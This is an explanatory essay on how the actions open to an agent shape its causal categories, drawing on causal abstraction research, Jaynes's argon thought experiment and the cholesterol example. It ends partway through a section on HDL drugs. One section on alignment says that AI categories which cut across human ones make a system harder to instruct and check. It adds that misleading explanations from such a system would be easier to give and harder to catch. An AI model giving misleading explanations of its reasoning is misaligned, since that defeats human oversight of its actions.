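# Powers of intervention and the causal categories of AI systems and humans

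## How the actions open to an agent can shape its categories

People describe the world with variables such as temperature, cancer type and price. Each variable leaves out almost everything about the system it describes and keeps the little that bears on what will happen next, and often on what somebody can do about it. Researchers in machine learning, statistics and the philosophy of science have tried to define when such a summary is good, and in much of their work the answer depends on which actions are available. An AI system that can place single molecules, alter an image pixel by pixel or reprice a whole shop many times an hour can act in ways that people can't, so it may find other summaries useful. Its categories could be finer versions of the human ones. They could also cut across the human ones, which would make the system much harder to instruct and check.

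### A drawer of batteries

A drawer of loose batteries might contain ordinary alkaline cells and rechargeable nickel cells, with some of each kind charged and some flat. A battery's *microstate* is its full physical description, down to the position of every ion. A person who wants to light a lamp sorts the batteries into charged and flat, not by microstate. Whether a battery is charged or flat is a *macro-variable*, a quantity or category that groups many microstates together. Putting a battery into the lamp is an *intervention*, an action that sets or changes some part of a system from outside. An agent's *repertoire* is the set of all interventions it can carry out.

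Suppose the person buys a charger that rejects alkaline cells. The new repertoire contains every action in the old one and adds charging, so the two are *nested*. Flat batteries no longer all behave alike, because a few hours in the charger revive the nickel ones and do nothing for the rest. The old category "flat" therefore divides into two smaller categories, which is called *splitting*. The charged batteries stay in one category, since they light the lamp whether or not they are put in the charger first.

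A scrap dealer with a furnace and no lamp would sort the drawer differently. Melting a nickel cell gives a useful amount of nickel whether or not the cell holds a charge, and melting an alkaline cell gives hardly any. Each of the dealer's categories therefore includes some charged batteries and some flat ones. Categories that overlap the old ones without fitting inside them are *cross-cutting*. The dealer and the lamp owner can each do something the other can't, so neither one's set of possible actions contains the other's.

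Scientists choose variables under similar pressures. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) begins with the example of a gas. A litre holds around 10²² molecules, too many to measure, and a model of every molecule would be a poor tool for someone who only wants to reason about temperature and pressure. The paper's formalism makes the available interventions part of the causal model. In one example, a room has two light bulbs and a window. The person in it cannot reach the switch but can take the bulbs out, so the model allows four interventions (remove one bulb, remove the other, remove both, do nothing) and none that turns a bulb on.

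### Grouping states by their effects

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, asked which features of an image cause a viewer's behaviour and which merely go along with it. Write Y for the behaviour, or for any other outcome of interest, and write P(Y | do(x)) for the probabilities of the possible outcomes after somebody sets the system to microstate x. Their rule puts two microstates in the same category when

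P(Y | do(x1)) = P(Y | do(x2)).

The resulting set of categories is the *causal partition*. The "do" matters because setting a value can have different implications from observing it. A barometer needle is a good guide to the weather, but pushing the needle does not bring sunshine, so the chance of sun given an observed reading differs from the chance of sun when someone forces the needle to that reading.

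In the running example, an image may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. A horizontal bar makes the behaviour more likely. A vertical bar accompanies the behaviour just as reliably, but only because a hidden factor produces both the bar and the behaviour. Drawing a vertical bar into the image does not change the behaviour, so the causal partition divides images into two categories, those with a horizontal bar and those without one.

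In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016) extended the idea to cases where the effects also have to be sorted into categories. They simulated 100 neurons responding to 10,000 images, divided equally among images with a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both bars and only noise. A horizontal bar triggered a joint pulse in half of the neurons with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar triggered a 30-hertz rhythm in the same neurons with the same probability. The other neurons followed a separate rhythm half the time, regardless of the image. The algorithm recovered the four kinds of image and the four kinds of response from shuffled recordings, and it left out the separate rhythm, which was conspicuous but not caused by the images. Chalupka and colleagues describe the causal partition as the coarsest description that keeps all the causal information.

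A learner that can only observe can still narrow down the causal categories. Chalupka and colleagues proved that, except in a vanishingly small set of special cases, microstates with the same observed statistics also have the same causal effect. The categories of a good passive predictor are then either the causal categories or subdivisions of them, and one experiment per observed category is enough to find out which to merge. This supports the view that categories come more from the world than from an agent's powers of action. But the theorem applies only to the interventions in its definition. Records of batteries in lamps don't show what a charger would do, so no amount of such data will distinguish flat batteries that can be recharged from those that can't.

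The definition also assumes an agent that can put the system into any microstate, because it compares all microstates by what happens after someone sets the system to each one. This is realistic for images, since a computer can display any array of pixels, but nobody can set a gas, a tumour or an electorate to a microstate of their choice. People often don't know which microstate their own action has produced. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) points out that they may know a manipulation only by its high-level description, because they can't see the details of how it came about.

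*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example of how an agent's categories can depend on what it cannot do. A campaign can air either or both of two advertisements to 99 voters. The voters form three groups of 33, and everyone within a group responds to the advertisements with the same probabilities. A coarse model that keeps only the three group totals and the winner correctly predicts the campaign's effects. Beckers and Halpern stress that this works only because nobody can set a single vote. Making voter 3 vote yes corresponds to no clear action in the coarse model. A campaign that could sway voters one at a time would have to add to the three groups or abandon them.

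### Adding the agent's repertoire

One repair is to compare states by what a particular agent can do from them. Let A be the agent's repertoire. Two states s1 and s2 are equivalent for that agent when

P(Y | s1, do(a)) = P(Y | s2, do(a)) for every action a in A.

The agent now finds the system in some state and acts on it, whereas in the causal partition somebody sets the state. The two definitions agree if the only action in A is to leave the system alone and somebody else has set its state from outside.

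Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards, has a stricter version of this definition called *bisimulation*. As Rosas (2026) describes it in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, two states count as the same when every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to each category of next states. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) considers groupings relative to a set of skills, which are longer routines, instead of single-step actions. Changing the skills may change the grouping even when the environment stays the same.

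Suppose an agent gains actions and loses none, so its new repertoire B contains every action in its old repertoire A, while the tracked outcomes Y stay the same.

- Suppose s1 and s2 are equivalent under B. Then every action in B gives the same outcome distribution from both states.
- Every action in A is also in B. So every action in A gives the same outcome distribution from both states, and s1 and s2 are equivalent under A.
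- Each B-category therefore lies wholly inside one A-category.

New actions can split the old categories or leave them unchanged. They cannot produce a cross-cutting category, because it would group two states that the actions in A already distinguish. The same result holds for bisimulation if the rewards stay fixed. A grouping that passes the test for every action in the larger set B also passes it for every action in A, so the coarsest grouping that works for A is at least as coarse as the one for B.

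Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for whole models of an environment. They call two models equivalent if both give the same results in a planning step for a chosen set of policies (rules for acting) and a chosen set of functions that assign values to states. Enlarging either set can shrink the class of models equivalent to the true one, but never expand it. If the sets include every policy and every function, the class contains only a perfect model.

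However, an agent with more power does not always need more distinctions. If an action leaves a system in the same state wherever it started, its outcome gives no basis for distinguishing the starting states. For example, someone with a machine that turned any old battery into a new, charged one would have little reason to keep track of which old batteries still worked.

When neither agent's repertoire contains the other's, their categories may cross-cut, as the scrap dealer shows. The agents may also disagree about which variable is the cause, as in an example from Janzing and Garrido Mejia's *Phenomenological Causality* (2022). The example has four quantities. X1 drives Y1, so that Y1 always equals X1 unless somebody interferes, and Y2 drives X2 in the same way. The only variables used to describe the system are two averages, X̄ for the two X quantities and Ȳ for the two Y quantities.

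One agent can change only X1 and Y1. Raising X1 by 2 raises both averages by 1, while raising Y1 by 2 raises Ȳ by 1 and leaves X̄ unchanged, so this agent will conclude that X̄ causes Ȳ. A second agent can change only X2 and Y2, and the same reasoning leads it to conclude that Ȳ causes X̄. Each agent is right about the effects of its own actions. Janzing and Garrido Mejia infer that even the causal direction depends on the available actions and is not a property of the system alone. That may be too strong as a general lesson, since the underlying arrows between the four quantities never change. An agent able to change all four would see that the effect of raising X̄ depends on whether it changes X1 or X2, and it would drop both averages and keep the four separate quantities.

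### When there is room for fewer categories

The proof about nested repertoires covers agents that keep every distinction that has any effect, which almost no real agent can do. Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025) note in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* that if each microstate has a slightly different effect, the causal partition puts every microstate in its own category and simplifies nothing.

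Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, object that requiring exactly equal probabilities also ignores what the agent cares about. In their invented figures, a Marlboro smoker has a 2.6 per cent chance of dying before fifty, a smoker of other brands 2.4 per cent and a non-smoker 0.1 per cent. The causal partition separates the two kinds of smoker because of this tiny difference. More oddly, it merges death before fifty with death after ninety, because every smoking habit in the example makes the two equally likely. Kinney and Watson would instead group options by expected utility, the average payoff weighted by probability. In the example, not smoking has the highest expected utility, about 1,947 units, and both kinds of smoking fall in the same group of options to reject.

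The guarantee for nested repertoires can fail when tasks have different payoffs and room for categories is limited. In a constructed example, two bits, u and v, describe four equally likely states. People can do one task, worth 1, that requires knowing u. An AI system can do that task and another, worth 10, that requires knowing v. A blind guess on either task succeeds half the time, so it earns half the task's value on average. People need two categories, u = 0 and u = 1.

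If the AI system has room for four categories, it keeps both bits and earns 11, and its categories merely split the human ones. If it has room for only two, it must choose which bit to keep. Keeping v earns 10 plus 0.5 for guessing at u, a total of 10.5. Keeping u earns 1 plus 5 for guessing at v, a total of 6. The system therefore does better keeping v, and each of its two categories then holds one state with u = 0 and one with u = 1. These categories cross-cut the human ones even though the system can take every action that humans can.

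| Categories the AI system keeps | Average earnings | Relation to the human categories |
|---|---|---|
| All four states apart | 11 | Splits them |
| Three: v always known, u known only when v = 1 | 10.75 | Cross-cuts them |
| Two: v = 0 and v = 1 | 10.5 | Cross-cuts them |
| Two: u = 0 and u = 1 | 6 | Identical |
| One category for everything | 5.5 | Merges them |

No other way of making two categories earns more than keeping v. Singling out one state and lumping the other three earns 8.25, and sorting states by whether u and v match earns 5.5. Keeping v is best whenever the extra task is worth more than the human one, so the exact numbers matter little. The result also holds without a hard limit on the number of categories. Once the system knows v, the human distinction adds only 0.5 to what it earns, so if storing each bit reduces earnings by a fixed amount between 0.5 and 5, the system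 does best to keep v and drop u.

Several formal frameworks address this trade-off. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) studies how far a variable can be compressed while keeping causal control over an outcome. The categories of Chalupka and colleagues are the special case in which compression loses no control. Grimm and colleagues argue that an agent with limited capacity should devote it to whatever its planning will use, which in the two-bit example is mostly v. Rosas sets separate limits on how much information an agent keeps about states and about actions, and proposes that the agent start learning with a coarse description and refine it once the remaining learning error is as small as the error caused by the coarseness. A learner following this rule might represent only v at first and add u later, so cross-cutting would be a temporary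 stage if the learner had enough capacity to refine its description.

The payoff of 10 in the example reflects the agent's goals as much as its powers. The extra power is what makes v worth knowing. People have no action that depends on v, so the bit is worth nothing to them, however much they would like the 10.

### Two hypotheses

The *repertoire hypothesis* is the claim that agents with different repertoires will form different causal categories. The *convergence hypothesis* is the claim that the structure of the world leads most capable learners to similar categories, whatever their repertoires.

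Different goals alone can lead agents to form different categories, which complicates comparisons between humans and machines. The online essay *Abstractions are not Natural* describes a game in which a player moves a cursor around a six-by-six grid of pixels and can flip the pixel under it between black and white. One player earns points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. Another earns points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the inner square. Both have the same actions, view of the grid and memory limits. If both must use short programs, the first will probably form categories for "top half" and "bottom half", and the second for "rim" and "centre". A difference between human and machine categories is therefore weak evidence for the repertoire hypothesis unless their goals, sensors and data were also similar.

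John Wentworth, whose natural abstraction hypothesis is the best-known form of the convergence claim, replied that goals and constraints need not match, as long as they push each system towards general-purpose abilities and the system attains them. He holds that an environment offers a definite set of useful abstractions, and that narrow or weak agents use some of them while very capable agents need nearly all.

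The two-bit example can be reconciled with Wentworth's picture. Both u and v could belong to the stock, and the AI system, with its limited capacity, would then have picked a different item from the one people use. With more capacity, it would hold both. His picture would be harder to reconcile with a system that had ample capacity and general abilities but still did without u, or with one whose categories matched nothing that people could find useful even after years of study.

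A post called *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a position in between. It argues that learners should arrive at similar abstractions when they face similar pressures in similar environments, but that the agreement may break down when the architecture or the training changes. The analogy is with animals' bodies. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast, while squid, which lack a backbone, meet the same need with a different shape. The actions available to an agent could easily be one of those pressures. Agreement among today's AI systems would not settle the matter. According to *an ontology of representations limits of universality*, these systems learn from a human-scale world already filtered through human instruments and theories, so some of what they share may come from those instruments and theories.

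### Why the answer matters for AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. People express their intentions and values in human categories such as "patient", "injury" or "consent", while a system pursues its goals in terms of its own model of the world. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* starts from this gap, noting that even a crude program for maximising the number of paperclips needs a model of the world that includes paperclips.

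If a system's categories split the human ones, each machine category lies inside one human category, so a lookup table can in principle translate the machine categories into human ones, though the table may be long. No such table can translate categories that cut across the human ones. Suppose people tell the AI system in the two-bit example never to act when u = 1. A system that has kept only v can obey only by luck or by never acting. No translator can recover u from its categories, because knowing v leaves the probability that u = 1 at one half. The designers would have to give the system more capacity, or attach a stake of more than 10 to u so that the system keeps it. Both remedies require the designers to know beforehand that u is what they care about.

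The system also becomes harder to check. People who inspect its internal workings, or ask it to explain itself, would have to follow reasoning in unfamiliar terms. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* counts this as an extra point of failure, since misleading explanations would be easier to give and harder to catch. But the essay argues that concepts for everyday objects such as dogs and tables will probably stay close to ours even in very advanced systems, because nothing picks out dogs much better than the features people already use. Concepts in physics and mathematics, and those a system invents for a special purpose, are more likely to differ from ours.

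The two hypotheses would lead to different plans where moral concepts are concerned. If most capable learners converge on roughly the human notion of goodness, handing decisions to them is less risky. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* warns that a system's notion of goodness might instead match the human one in a very large number of cases but diverge from it once strong optimisation acts on the difference between them.

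## Two kinds of argon: entropy and the experimenter's controls

Physicists use entropy to work out how much useful work a system can deliver and which changes will not reverse by themselves. When a body at absolute temperature T takes in a small amount of heat Q reversibly, meaning that a tiny change in conditions would send the heat back, its entropy rises by Q/T. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a system and its surroundings never falls. The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that entropy, unlike mass, depends partly on what the experimenter can control. He imagined a discovery about argon that is an unusually clear example of a new tool changing a scientific category.

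### Gibbs on mixing

If the two halves of a box hold equal amounts of two different gases at the same temperature and pressure, removing the partition lets the gases mix, and the entropy rises by nR ln 2, where n is the total number of moles and R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. Gibbs, in *Equilibrium of Heterogeneous Substances* (1875–78), noticed that this increase is the same for every pair of different gases, however similar they are. Yet if both halves hold the same gas, the increase is zero. Later writers called this abrupt drop the Gibbs paradox.

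Gibbs's explanation depends on what it takes to undo the mixing. With two different gases, all the molecules of the first kind have to go back into the left half, which requires some change elsewhere, such as heat passing from a warm body to a cold one. With a single gas, sliding the partition back in is enough. Each molecule doesn't have to return to its old side, because thermodynamic states are, in Gibbs's phrase, "incompletely defined". They specify only a few measurable quantities.

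He then imagined two gases that behave identically as gases and differ only in how readily they combine with some other substance. Mixing them would raise the entropy, even if every molecule followed the same path as in a mixing that left the entropy unchanged.

### Argon before and after Whifnium

Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, illustrates this by imagining that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which are identical except that A2 dissolves in an undiscovered element, Whifnium, and A1 does not. Today nobody could prepare a bottle of pure A1 or recognize one obtained by chance. Every measurement we can make on argon is consistent with a mixing entropy of zero.

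In the next century chemists have Whifnium and can fill bottles with either kind. They put A1 into a fraction f of the box and A2 into the rest, at equal pressure, and remove the partition. They now assign the mixing an entropy change of

ΔS = −nR[f ln f + (1 − f) ln(1 − f)].

For one mole in equal halves, this comes to R ln 2, or about 5.76 joules per kelvin. Multiplying by a temperature of 300 kelvin gives the maximum work the mixing could deliver, about 1.73 kilojoules, which is enough to lift a ten-kilogram weight nearly 18 metres. The University of Rhode Island's *Entropy of mixing* derives the same formula for helium and neon. The argon molecules may move exactly as they did before the discovery, but the discovery has changed what chemists can do with them.

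### Collecting the work with two pistons

The work is real only if some device can collect it. Jaynes's first device is a piston made of Whifnium, which lets A2 through but blocks A1. With one mole at 300 kelvin, A1 on the left and A2 on the right, the piston works as follows.

1. The chemist places the piston beside the partition, keeps the box in contact with a large heat bath and removes the partition.
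2. A2 seeps through the piston until its pressure is the same on both sides. It then exerts no net force on the piston. This spreading yields no work.
3. A1 cannot get through, so it pushes the piston to the right. The chemist lets the piston move slowly and lift a weight while A1 expands from half the box to the whole of it.
4. The expansion delivers ½RT ln 2, about 864 joules. An ideal gas at constant temperature has constant energy, so the same amount of heat flows in from the bath to pay for the work.

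That is half of the total. Step 2 wasted the other half, because A2 expanded without pushing anything. To recover it, Jaynes introduced a second element, Whafnium, which lets A1 through and stops A2. The two pistons start side by side in the middle of the box. A1 drives the Whifnium piston to the right, A2 drives the Whafnium piston to the left, and the mixture forms in the widening gap between them. Each piston delivers 864 joules.

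The work splits evenly because the box holds equal amounts of the two argons. If only a tenth of the argon were A1, the Whifnium piston alone would deliver about 574 of the 811 joules available, because A1 would expand tenfold. The work gained from a single new control therefore depends on what is in the box. Selective barriers also exist outside the story. Hot palladium, for example, lets hydrogen through and holds back other gases.

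### An apparent breach of the second law

An observer who has never heard of A1, A2 or the pistons sees nothing happen when the argon mixes freely. When somebody uses the pistons, the observer sees 1.73 kilojoules of heat leave the bath and turn entirely into work. The argon ends with the same temperature, pressure and energy it had at the start, so the observer concludes that its entropy has not changed. But the bath has lost 5.76 joules per kelvin of entropy, so the total seems to have fallen, which the second law rules out.

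An observer who knows about the two kinds counts an entropy increase of 5.76 joules per kelvin for the argon, which equals the entropy the bath lost. Slowly pushing the pistons back would use up the work, return the heat to the bath and separate the gases again.

The first observer could find the mistake by asking to see the demonstration again. The argon looks the same before and after, but the pistons extract work from it only once. In the formal model, the unmixed and mixed states are equivalent for every action in the old repertoire, and the pistons add an action that distinguishes them. Jaynes recommended treating any apparent breach of the second law as a sign that somebody has overlooked a variable. He also restated the law in terms of the experimenter's controls: nobody can reliably lower the entropy by manipulating only the variables used to define it. The informed observer could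 make the same mistake as the ignorant one, since A2 might itself consist of two kinds that a third element could separate, and so on without end.

### Maxwell and the being that handles single molecules

James Clerk Maxwell had recognised much of this by 1878, in an encyclopaedia article on diffusion included in *The Scientific Papers of James Clerk Maxwell*. He wrote that two gases "hitherto supposed to be the same" might turn out to be different, and that someone might find a reversible way to separate them. People would then have to accept that letting the gases mix had wasted available energy.

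Maxwell defined dissipated energy as energy that we cannot take hold of and direct as we please. He thought the notion would never occur to a being who could not use any of nature's energy, or to one who could follow every molecule and seize it at the right moment. Only a being in between, who can take hold of some forms of energy and not others, sees energy steadily becoming unavailable. He compared this to a neatly written memorandum book, which looks hopelessly confused to most readers but not to its owner or to someone who cannot read.

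The second being is the extreme case of a large repertoire. Maxwell's remark probably goes too far in suggesting that an agent with enough control over molecules would have no use for entropy, a central variable of human physics. Physicists later worked out that a being who sorts molecules must record what it learns about them, and that erasing the record to make room for more takes work. So even if the being no longer needed the entropy of argon, it would still need something like entropy to manage its own memory.

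### Isotopes

Jaynes thought the discovery of isotopes came very close to his story. Isotopes of an element have the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons, so they have different masses and nearly the same chemistry. According to Jaynes, the discovery made textbooks unclear about whether to count the entropy of mixing isotopes.

A difference in mass lets experimenters separate two gases, as Whifnium does in the story. Maxwell had already described one way to use it. If a very long horizontal tube is filled with a mixture of two gases of different densities and slowly raised until it is upright, the gases partly separate. A gas centrifuge applies the same principle, with rapid spinning in place of gravity. Enrichment plants use centrifuges to separate uranium-235, about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, from the much more common uranium-238. The two are different materials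 to a reactor builder, because slow neutrons readily split uranium-235 but not uranium-238. According to the entropy formula, the minimum work needed to separate a mole of natural uranium, as an ideal gas at 300 kelvin, is a little over 100 joules. Real plants use vastly more, so the formula gives the work needed with a perfect control but shows little about how hard it is to build one.

Separating isotopes also changed the meaning of some chemical numbers. Chlorine's atomic weight of about 35.45 had looked like a constant of nature, but it turned out to be an average over atoms of mass 35 and 37. Most of chemistry stayed the same. Both chlorine isotopes form the same salts, and if a reaction leaves their proportions unchanged, the entropy of mixing them cancels out of the calculation, so chemists can usually ignore it. Hydrogen is the main exception. Its heavy isotope, deuterium, has twice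 the mass of ordinary hydrogen, and reactions that break a bond to hydrogen often run several times more slowly with deuterium instead.

In all these cases the new categories lie inside the old ones. Every atom of uranium-235, for example, is an atom of uranium. This is because chemists gained the ability to sort atoms by mass and kept the ability to do chemistry. A laboratory that could only sort atoms by mass would have categories that cut across the elements. It would group argon-40 with calcium-40, which has almost the same mass, rather than with argon-36.

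### Does this make entropy subjective?

Critics object that entropy cannot depend on what somebody knows, since engines run the same whatever anyone believes about them. Jaynes answered that the number of fish you can catch is an objective fact, though it depends on how much you know about how fish behave. *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) defends the same position on the grounds that information affects how much work a person can extract.

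The reply is sound, but it doesn't separate knowledge from control. A chemist who has read about Whifnium but has none gets no work from the mixing, while a technician can get all 1.73 kilojoules by operating both pistons without knowing why they move. The work depends on the gas and the controls, and anyone can measure it with a weight and a ruler. Jaynes himself had come close to saying this in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965), where he described entropy, on its "objective" side, as reflecting how much control an experimenter has over the microstate when only the usual large-scale quantities can be set. A crystal of Rochelle salt has one entropy function for experiments that vary temperature and pressure, and another for experiments that vary temperature, strain and electric polarisation, so asking for "the" entropy of the crystal makes no sense until somebody chooses the variables.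 McGlynn (2025), in *Reminder of Jaynes' views on two key issues of Gibbsian statistical mechanics*, applies this to the argon story and says that the two observers are describing different thermodynamic systems, even though they have the same physical system in front of them.

It is harder to say whose controls count. In an influential answer, the physicist Nico van Kampen argues that the right entropy formula depends on whether the experimenter is able and willing to tell the gases apart. Many readers have taken the test to be whether a selective membrane could, in principle, separate them. Wills examines van Kampen's answer in *Homogeneity and Identity in Thermodynamics*, objects that such accounts never define "identical" within thermodynamics, and proposes a definition based on homogeneity.

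Whether A1 and A2 were different gases before the discovery of Whifnium depends on whether we count membranes that are possible in principle or only those that exist. If possible membranes count, the gases were always different and the discovery only revealed it. Physics then fixes a single finest set of distinctions, and laboratories move towards it as their equipment improves, much as the convergence hypothesis would suggest. If only existing membranes count, the category changed when the equipment did. The second reading is more useful for predicting which distinctions a working chemist will use.

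Some physicists still want an entropy of mixing that depends on the gases alone. *Resolving the Gibbs Paradox through Local Free Space and Collision Potential* (2026) looks for one in the properties of the molecules, while granting that the entropy due to mixing alone is hard to measure directly. Argon would be a problem for any such measure because A1 and A2 collide in exactly the same way. An entropy built from their collisions would presumably be zero, even though the pistons would still lift the weight.

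### The quantum challenge

Jaynes assumed that an experimenter with no device sensitive to the difference between two gases cannot get work from that difference. Yadin, Morris and Adesso (2020), in *Mixing indistinguishable systems leads to a quantum Gibbs paradox*, found that this is false for quantum particles. In their model, the two gases differ only in spin, an internal property with two values. An "informed" observer can measure both spin and position, while an "ignorant" one can act on position alone. If the particles are classical, the ignorant observer gets no work from the difference, as Jaynes assumed. If they are quantum, the ignorant observer can extract almost as much work as the informed one, provided the gas is thin and the number of particles is large.

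The reason is that swapping two identical particles must leave their joint quantum state unchanged or only reverse its sign, depending on the type of particle. This rule covers spin and position together, so the pattern of positions depends partly on the spins. Piccolini, Karczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Colloquium*, describe a known optical effect that works the same way. Two photons meet at a half-reflecting mirror. If they are alike in every respect, they always leave on the same side, but if their internal states are fully different, they leave on opposite sides half the time. This happens even if neither the mirror nor the detectors respond to the internal state.

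By the formulas of Yadin and colleagues, with 1,000 particles of each kind in a thin enough gas, an ignorant observer can extract only about 0.3 per cent less work than an informed one. To do this, the observer must act on joint states spread over many positions at once, which may be as hard as building a general-purpose quantum computer. Someone who can only count the particles in each place gets no work from the mixing, as Jaynes argued.

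So the result is compatible with the idea that entropy depends on the available operations, but it corrects the guess about what those operations are. The ignorant observer would also learn that the gases differ, because two samples of one gas always show the same symmetry in their positions, while two different gases, with ten particles of each kind, would show it about once in 185,000 trials. A list of an agent's instruments can therefore badly understate the distinctions the agent can make, if it can combine simple actions in unexpected ways.

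Quantum theory also smooths out Gibbs's abrupt drop. In *Explanation of the Gibbs paradox within the framework of quantum thermodynamics*, Allahverdyan and Nieuwenhuizen proposed stating the paradox in terms of work, and showed that the work available from mixing shrinks continuously to zero as the gases become alike. Distinguishing two similar gases can therefore yield very little work, and an agent with limited memory might reasonably ignore the difference.

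### How "argon" divides

Tseng and Caticha (2001), in *Yet another resolution of the Gibbs paradox*, show how the number of arrangements each state covers changes when experiments reveal two kinds of particle where there seemed to be one. When all N particles count as alike, physicists treat arrangements that differ only by swapping particles as the same state, so each state covers N! arrangements (N! is N × (N − 1) × … × 1). Once there are Na particles of one kind and Nb of the other, only swaps within a kind leave the state the same, so each new state covers Na! × Nb! arrangements.

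With two particles of each kind, an old state covering 24 arrangements divides into six new ones covering four each. For a mole of argon in equal halves, each old state contains about 2 raised to the number of molecules new states. Multiplying the natural logarithm of that number by Boltzmann's constant (the gas constant per molecule) gives the entropy of mixing, R ln 2, or 5.76 joules per kelvin. The entropy of mixing therefore measures how finely the new control splits the old category. Each new state lies within a single old one, as the proof about nested repertoires requires.

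The old category is also still useful. Tseng and Caticha point out that no two fat droplets in milk are exactly alike, yet a model that treats them as identical accounts for most large-scale measurements on milk. Chemists in Jaynes's next century could likewise choose not to use their pistons, still treat argon's entropy of mixing as zero, and correctly predict every experiment that the older equipment allows. Their predictions would fail only if someone else in the laboratory used the pistons.

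## Total cholesterol: one variable, several ways to change it

Doctors once judged the danger of heart disease largely by total cholesterol, one figure for all the cholesterol in a patient's blood. To test whether it mattered, researchers put patients on diets that raised or lowered it. Rubenstein and colleagues recall that the results conflicted: in some experiments a higher total led to less heart disease, and in others to more. The usual explanation is that blood carries cholesterol in different particles, mainly low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). LDL promotes heart disease and HDL supposedly prevents it, so two diets could have the same effect on total cholesterol but opposite effects on heart disease. The diet researchers already had several tools and used a single name for what they all did, whereas the chemists in the argon story split a category after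 gaining a new tool.

### Ambiguous manipulations

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) calls a manipulation *ambiguous* when the value of the manipulated variable doesn't determine the underlying causes. It uses the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of LDL and HDL. The instruction "lower total cholesterol by 30" doesn't specify how much LDL or HDL should change.

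Suppose a patient's risk of heart disease rises by 1 percentage point for every 10 units of LDL and falls by 1 point for every 10 units of HDL. Three diets that each cut total cholesterol by 30 units then have very different effects on that risk.

| Diet | Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −30 | 0 | −3 points |
| B | 0 | −30 | +3 points |
| C | −20 | −10 | −1 point |

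In Spirtes and Scheines's example, HDL and LDL cholesterol are each either low or high. People with high HDL and low LDL have a 10 per cent risk of heart disease, and people with low HDL and high LDL have an 80 per cent risk. Total cholesterol is "medium" in both cases, so a doctor who brings a patient's total to medium could produce either risk. Among people observed to have a medium total in the imaginary population, about 61 per cent have heart disease, because most of them have the harmful mixture. This differs from the risk produced by either way of setting the total to medium.

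A randomised trial in which everyone in the treatment group takes the same drug would not expose the problem. It would give one clear answer, and nothing in the data would show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol would have given a different one. Spirtes and Scheines would rather report both possible risks, or admit that the answer is unknown. A researcher could also average over the different ways of setting the variable, as *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* does. Equal weights give a risk of 45 per cent here, but someone has to choose the weights, and sensible ones depend on which drugs and diets people use.

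Changing a variable can have a definite effect on one outcome and an ambiguous effect on another. In a second version of the example, heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, so both ways of reaching a medium total give a risk of 30 per cent. Another disease depends only on HDL, and its risk is still 20 per cent with one way of reaching that total and 90 per cent with the other.

Passive data can sometimes reveal the ambiguity. *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, by Casini, Moneta and Capasso, considers a case in which HDL causes one disease and LDL independently causes another. The diseases are unrelated across the whole population but associated among people with the same total cholesterol, because someone with less HDL must have more LDL. On Spirtes and Scheines's figures, among people with medium total cholesterol, the LDL disease affects 78 per cent of those without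 the HDL disease and 49 per cent of those with it. From this pattern, standard software for finding causes would wrongly identify the two diseases as causes of total cholesterol. The paper gives conditions under which a researcher can instead recognise the total as a mixture. An observer might therefore learn that a variable needs dividing even before anyone can act on its parts, which favours the convergence hypothesis.

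### When a summary is safe to act on

Rubenstein and colleagues give a general test that compares two ways of predicting an action's effect. The first calculates the effect on every low-level quantity and then summarises the result. The second translates the action into coarse terms, such as "lower the total by 30", and predicts the effect with the coarse model. If both give the same probabilities for every action in the repertoire, the coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one. A macro-variable is therefore sound for a repertoire when every available way of setting it to a given value has the same effect on the outcomes of interest. Beckers and Halpern conclude that we should not add variables together if equal sums can lead to different outcomes.

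A variable can pass this test because its parts all have the same effect. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, the average of several causes is sound if each cause has the same total effect on the outcomes. For instance, if HDL were exactly as harmful as LDL, it wouldn't matter which one a diet reduced.

A variable can also pass because the agent cannot separate its parts. Suppose every diet in use resembles diet C and takes two-thirds of any reduction from LDL. Each 30-unit cut in the total then lowers the risk by 1 point, and doctors can safely plan with the total alone. Then a company releases a pill that lowers LDL without changing HDL. A 30-unit cut now lowers the risk by 1 point if it comes from diet and by 3 if it comes from the pill. LDL and HDL affect the risk as they did before, but doctors can no longer safely plan with the total alone because they have a wider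 set of methods.

The test must hold for every action, so adding actions can make a sound variable unsound, but not the reverse. Rubenstein and colleagues note that all the transformations they prove exact would fail to be exact if they allowed more interventions.

The test is too easy for an agent that can do very little. Beckers and Halpern point out that two unrelated models count as exact transformations of each other if each has only one possible state and no interventions. They therefore want a coarse model to work whatever the probabilities of the background conditions, and they want the translation of actions to follow from the translation of states. Even then, they sometimes have to restrict the actions. In one example, they describe a moving object above the ground by its kinetic and potential energy instead of its mass, speed and height. Setting all three quantities fixes both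 energies, but setting only the mass doesn't, because the energies also depend on speed and height, so they exclude that action. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) adds a practical reason to restrict actions, which is that some interventions in a model don't correspond to anything a person could obviously do.

### Drugs that raise HDL

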